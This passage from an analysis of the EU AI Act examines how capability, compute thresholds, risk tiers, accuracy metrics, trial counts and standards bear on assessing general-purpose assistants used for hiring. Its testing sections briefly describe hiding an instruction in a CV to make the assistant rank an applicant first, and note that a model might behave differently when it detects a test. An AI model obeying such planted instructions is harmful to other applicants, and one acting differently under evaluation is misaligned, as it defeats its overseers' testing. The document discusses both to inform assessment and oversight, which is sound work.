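Capability affects this test indirectly. The Commission would apply it "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities. A leading assistant is an obvious hiring tool in a way that a model unable to make sense of a CV is not, so its provider has more uses to exclude. But a provider that convincingly excludes every listed use can keep even the most capable assistant out of the high-risk class.

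A provider could object that this reading goes beyond the text of the law. Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions hiring has not specified it. Relying on what is foreseeable also makes it harder to distinguish intended use from foreseeable misuse. But a company that advertises an assistant for any office task has described a purpose that includes sorting job applications, and it would be odd if vaguer advertising led to lighter duties.

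The draft is stricter about intention in some places. For systems that influence elections, the European Commission requires the system to be directed at influencing voters and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A chatbot that declines to give voting advice, or gives only neutral information about the election, falls outside the class. A footnote on recruitment likewise states that software for assessing tenders is not high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person. These passages are hard to reconcile with a general presumption that a broadly marketed system is meant for every feasible use.

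The final guidelines may settle the point. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not bind the courts, however, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If the draft's reading holds, a leading assistant that is high-risk because its purpose includes hiring will still go through internal control under Annex VI. So even under a broad reading of intended purpose, most of the highly capable systems classed as high-risk would not need an outside assessor.

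### One model, two purposes

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates a model separately from the system built on it. The provider of a language model has duties under Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. If one company builds that model into a recruitment tool and another builds it into a recipe app, only the first company has the duties for high-risk systems.

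This division applies the strictest checks where decisions directly affect people, but it can miss dangers that come from the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training, and that no single application reveals them all. An assessor of the recruitment tool would have no reason to check whether its model could help someone attack a computer network.

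A system's purpose can also change after sale. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's obligations in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

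An employer that configures a general assistant to shortlist applicants, against the provider's stated limits, appears to fall under the last of these. It would then need technical documentation for a system whose training it knows little about. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to cooperate and supply information, but not if the provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore keep the original provider out of the high-risk regime and relieve it of the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion.

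It is still unclear how much an employer must do before it has "modified" a system's purpose. Telling staff to paste CVs into a chatbot may or may not be enough, since it changes nothing in the software. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the Brussels research centre CERRE.

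### Abilities that come from tools

A language model by itself produces text. The same model can order goods, alter files or probe a network if it is connected to a web browser, a payment service and a program that runs code. These connections change what the model can do without changing its parameters or the computation spent on its training.

Systems that plan and carry out such steps with little human involvement are called AI agents, a term the Act does not define. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it operates in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents have similar internal designs, so an agent's design is little help in determining which rules apply to it.

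Nannini and colleagues' comparison of agents shows how little these rules depend on capability. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk, but a coding agent that writes software, runs it and deploys it to test servers is not. They report, however, that a draft cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. The coding agent is mainly subject to transparency duties, and to the Cyber Resilience Act where its code goes into products. It would probably be the more dangerous of the two if an attacker took control of both.

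The European Commission's draft would stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. It treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it extends this to agents that work through linked actions. The parts must still serve a high-risk purpose together, so a set of agents with no listed purpose stays outside the class, however capable they are in combination.

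### Where the Act does use capability

For general-purpose models, capability decides whether the strictest duties apply. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, an online copy of the Act's explanatory text with its definitions, defines these as capabilities at least as strong as those of the leading general-purpose models. Systemic risk is the large-scale risk specific to such capabilities, including serious effects on public health, security or society that can spread through the many products built on a model.

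A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the most advanced models, so a model that qualifies today may no longer qualify once better ones appear, even if it can do just as much harm. The temperature thresholds for protective equipment, by contrast, don't change when a manufacturer makes a better glove. A capability tier could use either kind of definition, but one that is relative to other models would move models between tiers even when they had not changed.

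A model can enter the class if an evaluation using suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, establishes that it has high-impact capabilities. The Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to make that case itself.

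The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
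- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The designation criteria include the tools a model can use, unlike the rules for high-risk systems. They also include popularity, which is not a capability. Designation is a judgement on all the criteria together, with no formula for combining them.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts. Changes are expected as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient (Recital 111). The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold, which Nannini and colleagues still cited in April 2026.

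### How to estimate training compute

For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good approximation of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process a token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many again, which makes six in total. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

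6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25

This model just passes the threshold. With 3.8 trillion tokens, its training would take only about 9.1 × 10^24 operations, but under Recital 111 the provider would also have to count other work meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Another 10^24 operations on that work would bring the total to about 1.01 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

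Compute is a practical criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins, at little expense and without any test that the model might fail on purpose or by accident. But it measures what went into a model, and the same total can produce quite different results. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.8 trillion tokens takes as many operations to train as the one above, yet is a quarter of its size and much cheaper to run. Better data or a better algorithm can yield a more capable model from fewer operations. Training compute also leaves out gains made afterwards, when users supply tools or let the model spend longer on a problem.

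In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so using the total parameter count in the formula would be misleading. If 40 billion of 400 billion parameters are active at a time, the formula gives about 10^24 operations for 4.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of the earlier figure. Yew and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised compute thresholds as a proxy that firms can game.

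A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as computers improve. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that systemic-risk duties would cover only 5 to 15 providers. Their statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays that report's finding that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, ten times the EU's figure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 as its threshold, as Schwab and colleagues note.

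The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, consider criteria related to capability, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. A higher threshold would restore the original focus, but it would still be based on compute, so it would exclude a model that reached dangerous abilities with fewer operations, unless the Commission designated that model individually.

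### Proposals to measure capability more directly

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published a collection of external studies in October 2025 to inform this work. The studies examine the compute, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks of general-purpose models. They are advisory and do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

The report on compute in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would keep compute as the measure but make it more reliable. It calls for standard ways to count operations in complex designs and discusses how to verify declared and undeclared training runs. Options include comparing measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. The report also proposes that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training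 run, before the model exists.

A different report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes deriving a capability score from existing benchmarks in areas such as advanced science, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A statistical method called principal component analysis extracts this common pattern and gives each benchmark a weight, so the results can be combined into one score. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its score passed a threshold based on a reference model, which the enforcement authority would choose in light of law, policy and risk.

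Such a score would come closer to what Article 51 describes, but it would measure general ability, so two models with equal scores could differ greatly in their knowledge of dangerous biology. The score would also need new benchmarks whenever the leading models reached the top of the old ones. For a conformity module, the choice of reference model would matter most, because it would determine how many providers faced the stricter procedure.

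CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a study which argues that the number of people using a model matters because wide use can itself affect society on a large scale. Counting users fits Annex XIII, but it would further weaken the link between the risk class and capability, since a mediocre model with a hundred million users might qualify when a much more capable one with a few hundred might not.

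### The risk tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act draws no further distinctions by capability among models with systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, draws them by requiring signatories to define their own tiers for the risks their models pose. The Code is a voluntary way for providers to comply with binding duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

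Measure 4.1 of the Code sets three conditions for these tiers. The provider must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the provider may use other criteria, except for the four risks the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

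On a hypothetical scale for cyber attacks, a model in the lowest tier might help novices use known attack tools, one in the middle tier might find new flaws in ordinary software, and one in the top tier might break into well-defended networks without human help. A provider whose best model had reached the middle tier would have to describe in advance the safeguards for each tier. Under Measure 1.1, it would also have to estimate when it would have a model in the top tier, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and justify the estimate.

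The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, applying a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that users might circumvent. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The Code also provides for external evaluation in some circumstances.

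Like the categories of protective equipment, these tiers require stronger measures as the danger increases. But each provider defines its own tiers, so a middle tier at one company may not match a middle tier at another. Reaching a tier triggers safeguards but doesn't change the assessment procedure. To turn the tiers into conformity modules, legislators would have to set common boundaries and decide who checks the provider's work at each level.

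The signatories and the AI Office have begun to discuss some of the details. They considered combining forecasts from several companies into an estimate for the whole industry at one meeting, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. In July 2026 they discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its model by how much risk it adds to that of models already available. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the AI Office would accept these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Without that limit, one careless release could lower the standard for all other companies.

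The research memo *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), questions whether capability should come first. It defines tiers by expected harm, meaning how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, but a 5% chance might not be. Capability is only one input, alongside the skill of potential attackers and the strength of society's defences. The same model may be less dangerous once hospitals have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

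Caputo and colleagues accept that capability tests are comparatively simple and avoid the uncertainty of estimating harm, but they would use capability tiers only where neither numerical estimates nor detailed scenarios are possible. The Code instead requires capability tiers and makes risk estimates optional. This has some merit for a legal procedure, since an assessor can repeat a test of what a model does more easily than a forecast of what criminals will do with it. However, two models in the same tier may present quite different risks.

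### Thresholds that companies set

Companies already set capability thresholds in their own safety policies. Caputo and colleagues describe where to set them as a political question, left to developers in the absence of regulation. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation, has published a sample policy, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on risk tiers. METR offers it as an example and does not claim that following it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

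Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one threshold for help with existing chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

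Both thresholds describe something a particular model can help a person do. An outside assessor could in principle examine the model and reach a different conclusion. The thresholds are also absolute, unlike the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, so a competitor's progress does not move a Claude model back below them.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, by contrast, concerns how far AI speeds up progress in AI, and it applies if the company observes or expects this acceleration. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

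A company can act on such a forecast by tightening its safeguards early. The forecast would be harder to use in a conformity module, because notified bodies certify existing products and organisations, but the forecast is about future models and the pace of a whole company's research. An assessor could review the reasoning behind it but would have no finished model to test it on.

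## Testing a general-purpose system against the essential requirements

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set out the results that a high-risk system must achieve, and Article 8 requires compliance to take into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. For a program that scores CVs for warehouse jobs, an assessor can work out from the purpose which inputs to try and which errors matter. A general-purpose system accepts whatever its users type, so an assessor has to decide both before testing.

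A provider might build an office assistant on another company's language model and advertise it for tasks such as drafting letters, summarising meetings and screening job applicants. A recruiter could then paste in a job description and a pile of CVs and ask, in her own words, for a shortlist. The screening makes the assistant high-risk. According to Legal 500, the rules for such systems start to apply in December 2027 whether or not the technical standards are ready. Under Annex VI, the provider's own staff would carry out the assessment.

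### Risk management and data

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. An assessor would check whether the provider has identified the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, taken measures against them and justified accepting the risks that remain. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance and that suit the intended purpose.

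A provider can draw up a sensible list of risks for the screening function. The assistant might reject suitable people, favour one group over another or credit an applicant with a degree she doesn't have. The list is harder to complete once it includes foreseeable misuse, since a recruiter could ask which applicants are likely to want parental leave, or tell the assistant to look them up online. Listing the risks for the rest of the product is harder still, because Article 9 covers the risks that arise when people use a system for its intended purpose. If that purpose is "any office task", the provider would have to address the risks when an employee asks about chest pain as well as those in hiring, and the article sets no limit on the list.

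Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. An assessor of a conventional CV ranker would ask where the past applications came from, who is missing from them and whether the old hiring decisions were biased. The assistant's language model was trained mostly on text that its developer gathered for no particular purpose, so it is unclear whom that text should represent. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 omnibus applies the quality criteria "whenever such data sets are used", but it does not specify how far a provider is responsible for data that another company chose and may not disclose.

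The provider does control the test data, so it could collect CVs from the occupations, languages and age groups that its customers recruit from, and check whether the assistant treats equally qualified people alike. This may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Providers of other systems and models may do the same under similar conditions, so the supplier of the language model could run its own check, though the article does not require it to.

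### Documentation, logs and instructions

Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents. An assessor would look for the intended purpose, the design, any components from other companies, signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a provider whose system suits many contexts should describe all of them, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*. A provider that lists twenty office tasks would then need evidence for each task. If the provider writes only "general assistance", the assessor has nothing to compare the evidence with.

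Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor its operation. For the screening, a useful record would hold the recruiter's prompt, the CVs, the model version, any web searches and the answer. An assessor could pick a rejected applicant and try to reconstruct what happened. But employees use the same chat window for meeting notes and travel plans, so the provider has to decide which conversations to record. Logging only a dedicated hiring mode will miss the recruiter who screens applicants in an ordinary chat, while logging everything will store a great deal of personal data unrelated to hiring.

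Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, here the employers that use the assistant. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances that may create risks. An assessor can compare the instructions with the test reports, and could also watch a few recruiters follow them. But the accuracy figure holds only for prompts like those the provider tested. If a recruiter adds "prefer people who will fit into a young team", that creates a different screening procedure, and the instructions give no accuracy figure for it.

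### Human oversight

Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. An assessor could plant errors in the assistant's answers and count how many the recruiters catch.

Suppose the assistant shortlists 50 of 1,000 applicants and the recruiter reads those 50 CVs carefully. She may notice an unsuitable person among them, but she won't see any suitable applicants the assistant rejected. Someone would have to read a sample of the rejected CVs to catch those errors.

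The point at which a person can step in also depends on how a general-purpose system is used. One recruiter asks for a second opinion on a single CV, while another connects the assistant to the company's mailbox and has it send the rejections. A reminder to read the CV may help the first recruiter, but it doesn't help the second once the rejections have gone out. The assessor would need to know which arrangement to test, but the customer may not choose one until after the sale.

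### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. To test robustness, an assessor could reorder the CVs, reformat them or repeat the same request, and see whether the shortlist stays the same. To test cybersecurity, the assessor could hide an instruction in a CV to rank that applicant first. The damage from a successful attack depends on the tools the customer has connected.

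Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it fulfils the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. There is no equivalent provision for accuracy, the requirement that depends most on knowing the right answer.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, examined what a provider must decide before it can claim an appropriate level of accuracy. They compared the Act, the Commission's instructions to the standards bodies and existing technical standards with published research on software that detects melanoma, but ran no experiment of their own. They identified four choices that the law leaves largely to the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and what score is good enough.

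The opening example is a melanoma-detection app whose maker claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy can be misleading in recruitment for the same reason. In the following invented example, 20 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. Precision is the share of shortlisted people who are suitable, recall is the share of suitable people who are shortlisted, and the F1 score combines the two.

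| Tool | Shortlisted | Suitable people on the list | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | None | 0% | None |
| Tool A | 50 | 15 | 96.0% | 30% | 75% | 0.43 |
| Tool B | 8 | 6 | 98.4% | 75% | 30% | 0.43 |

Tool A is less accurate than rejecting everyone. It does as well as tool B on F1, although B overlooks 14 suitable people and A overlooks five. A recruiter with little time might prefer B, but most suitable applicants would prefer A. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that choosing a metric means deciding whose errors matter more. They point out that reporting the metrics separately makes this decision easier for an outsider to see.

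The test data should resemble the people the system will assess, but balancing the data for age, sex and ethnicity at once requires a very large data set. Developers often settle for an imperfect balance, which can hide poor results for combinations such as older women from a minority group. They can use bootstrapping to show how much a score depends on the particular test set, by drawing many test sets from the same data and reporting the spread of scores.

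The analysis of melanoma software suggests that how well a system must perform depends on its role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should perform better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. Each recruiter who uses a general-purpose assistant decides whether it replaces or supplements her judgement.

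Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that melanoma is a relatively simple case, because researchers can compare the software's answers with labelled images. An assistant that screens job applicants is harder to test, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. An assessor can only compare the assistant's answers with recruiters' opinions or past decisions, which may contain the same bias the assessor is trying to detect.

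### How many trials a pass takes

Once a provider has defined a failure, it can work out how many trials it needs. Take a rare but serious one, such as the assistant inventing a criminal record for an applicant. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

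(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or more if failures occur.

| Failures seen in n trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
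|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 105,100 |

The provider should choose the row before it starts. If it keeps adding trials until it gets the result it wants, the 95% no longer holds.

The row with no failures requires the fewest trials, but it is also the most likely to reject a good system. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. If the provider plans 47,400 trials and allows one failure, the same assistant passes about 92% of the time.

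The bound also applies to the average failure rate across all applicants. If people over 60 account for 1% of the 30,000 trials, only 300 trials cover them, and 300 trials without a failure show only that their failure rate is below 1%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for each group would take 30,000 trials per group. Even then, an assistant that just met the limit could wrong 100 people in every million it screened.

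### Why open-ended use breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Trials of a machine that tests one kind of part in a factory can come close to meeting these assumptions, but trials of a chat assistant usually don't.

Suppose a tester reaches 30,000 trials by taking 300 CVs and wording the request in 100 ways for each. If failures depend mainly on the CV, the results are closer to those of 300 independent trials than 30,000. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each cluster and r is the correlation between results within it. With m = 100 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials count as about 2,750 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 900.

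It isn't obvious what counts as one trial. A ranking of 1,000 applicants is a single answer, but it affects 1,000 people, and each applicant's position depends on who else applied. If a recruiter asks ten follow-up questions, a mistake in the third answer can carry over into the rest.

An unrepresentative test sample is harder to fix. If the provider tested the assistant only on CVs for office jobs in English and German, and 2% of later requests concern nurses with foreign diplomas, the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate for those requests. In the worst case all of them fail, and the overall failure rate is about 2%, or 200 times what the provider thought it had shown. Customers also change how they use the assistant as they discover what it can do, so a representative sample may stop being representative within months.

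Some users look for failures on purpose. If a hidden instruction in a CV works in only one of a million possible wordings, random testing would almost never find it. Once an applicant finds that wording and posts it online, it may work every time. An assessor learns more about such attacks from a skilled person trying to break the system than from testing another 30,000 ordinary CVs, but that person's failed attempts do not provide a failure rate.

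The assessor also has to recognise the failures. Nobody is likely to read 30,000 shortlists closely, so providers may have another AI model grade them. If the grader misses half of the failures, a run with no detected failures supports a bound of only 6/n on the failure rate, and the provider needs 60,000 trials to support the same claim. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, more trials of the same kind would not solve the problem.

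A provider can make much of the calculation possible again by narrowing the product. It could offer a separate page for screening applicants that uses a fixed prompt, accepts only certain occupations and languages, and blocks follow-up requests. An assessor could then draw a fair sample and report a meaningful bound. But the bound would apply only to that page, and recruiters could still screen applicants in the ordinary chat unless the provider prevented it.

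### A self-certification exercise

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a real system's documents and behaviour. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation whose film changes in response to a viewer's facial expression, captured by a webcam. The system classifies each face as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

The researchers used a questionnaire-based catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They had earlier applied it to the original software but could not correct the faults they recorded, because the developers had abandoned the software. This time they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered reliability and fairness but, for lack of time, left out other dimensions with the same level of risk.

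| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in its answers | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (0 is certain, 1.39 is an even spread over four emotions) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by demographic group | Data lacked the labels | 62% to nearly 70% by race, 45.61% for people aged 70 and over |

The original software's documentation reported accuracy that looked tolerable for a choice among four emotions. Only technical testing revealed that the model gave all four almost the same probability each time, with 27% confidence, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. Under Annex VI, a provider examines its own documentation, so the assessment can miss this kind of fault even when every document is in order.

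The improved model had more than 300,000 adjustable parameters, up from about 1,700. Its training data also included an additional set of images labelled by sex, race and age, as well as pictures with poor lighting and simulated head coverings. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue in both dimensions and that the questions had helped guide its development.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the table suggests because the two versions were tested on different images. The team also judged its own work against a minimum accuracy of 60%, and an automated tool supplied the demographic labels. If the figures for confidence and accuracy cover the same images, the new model may be overconfident, because its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

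The result for people over 70 is directly relevant to general-purpose systems. The team accepted it because it could find no more training images and because older people are not the installation's main audience, and said other uses would require a solution first. The team could argue this because the installation had a narrow purpose. A provider that sells an assistant to every employer in Europe cannot set aside any group of applicants in this way.

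The exercise did not establish conformity with the AI Act, as the team stressed. The catalogue is older than the final Act and is not a harmonised standard, so a provider of an emotion recognition system that relied on it alone would still need a notified body.

### What the standards settle

The European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, and a later request moved the deadline to August 2026. By October 2026, the two bodies had delivered one of the standards.

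That standard, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for AI providers. The regulatory database Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a broader suite that applies to every sector. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow it gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption therefore covers how the assistant's provider organises its work, but not Articles 9 to 15, which concern the assistant itself.

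| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286:2026 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment since May 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
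| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development |

The numbers for the unfinished standards come from a list by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The list also includes a draft on evaluating computer vision, but that would not help test a system that reads CVs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a draft on accuracy and robustness, and a technical report in progress on language tasks, which would be closer to what the assistant does.

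The draft on risk management shows how much the finished standards may leave open. It covers identifying hazards, estimating and controlling the risks, and checking that the controls work. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* states that the risks include those to fundamental rights, such as discrimination in hiring. But according to the summary published by DIN, the German standards institute, the document specifies no acceptable levels of risk, so providers must set their own objective criteria. Two providers could both follow it even if one accepted ten times as many wrongful rejections as the other.

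Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to take the same approach. Standards committees usually avoid difficult questions of value, and there is little scientific agreement on acceptable error rates across so many uses. A standard could still help an assessor of the assistant by requiring the provider to report uncertainty and justify its sample, but it probably wouldn't establish whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough.

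People also disagree about who should make such decisions. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that private bodies were writing far-reaching rules without enough transparency or accountability. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she still asked the Commission for more transparency. But if standards let providers decide the level of risk, an open committee would not by itself give applicants a say in that decision.

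The Commission is preparing interim guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead refers providers to the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model therefore can't rely on the provider having met a harmonised standard.

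### Dependence on the model's supplier

The assistant's provider can run 30,000 trials through an ordinary programming interface, as long as the supplier doesn't change the model during the trials. The provider can't find out through the interface what data the model was trained on, which failures the supplier already knows about or why a particular answer went wrong, so it needs the supplier's help for Articles 10 and 11.

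Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The omnibus now expressly names AI models among the components. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

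The paragraph sets no minimum level of access beyond a reference to the state of the art. It also gives a small provider no obvious way to make a large supplier sign. If the supplier offers only its standard terms, the provider must decide whether they are sufficient, but may not know enough about the model to judge. If anyone can download the model, the licence might have to serve as the agreement.

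Article 25(2) deals with the employer that configures a general assistant to screen applicants and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In the amended text, the European Parliament and Council spell out what the original provider owes it, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

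The list helps an assessor decide where to look for failures, and a few hundred trials of a suspected weakness can reveal more than thousands of random ones. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to supply any of this. The employer could still test the assistant from the outside, but it would not learn enough about the training and design to meet Annex IV.

The exemption is reasonable because, without it, any customer could impose work on a provider by choosing a use the provider had ruled out. In effect, an employer that wants to screen applicants lawfully needs a supplier that permits that use. The weakness is that the exclusion is easy for the provider to write, and many employers may not read it before they start. Article 25(4) contains no matching exemption, but a model supplier that bans hiring in its terms can decline to make the agreement.

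In either case, Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from this duty. Suppliers must also publish a summary of the training content. Neither duty requires them to give access for testing, and a summary that lists large collections of web pages would not show how the model treats applicants with foreign names.

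### Updates and changes planned in advance

Test results apply only to the version that the assessor tested, so the 30,000 clean trials stop being valid evidence if the supplier replaces the language model. A provider that wanted the same evidence for each monthly update would need 360,000 trials a year to test for just one type of failure.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a system that has already passed a conformity assessment needs a new one only after a substantial modification, such as an unplanned change that affects compliance. The provider has to test a new model to find out whether it affects compliance, so deciding whether a new assessment is needed takes some of the same work as the assessment itself.

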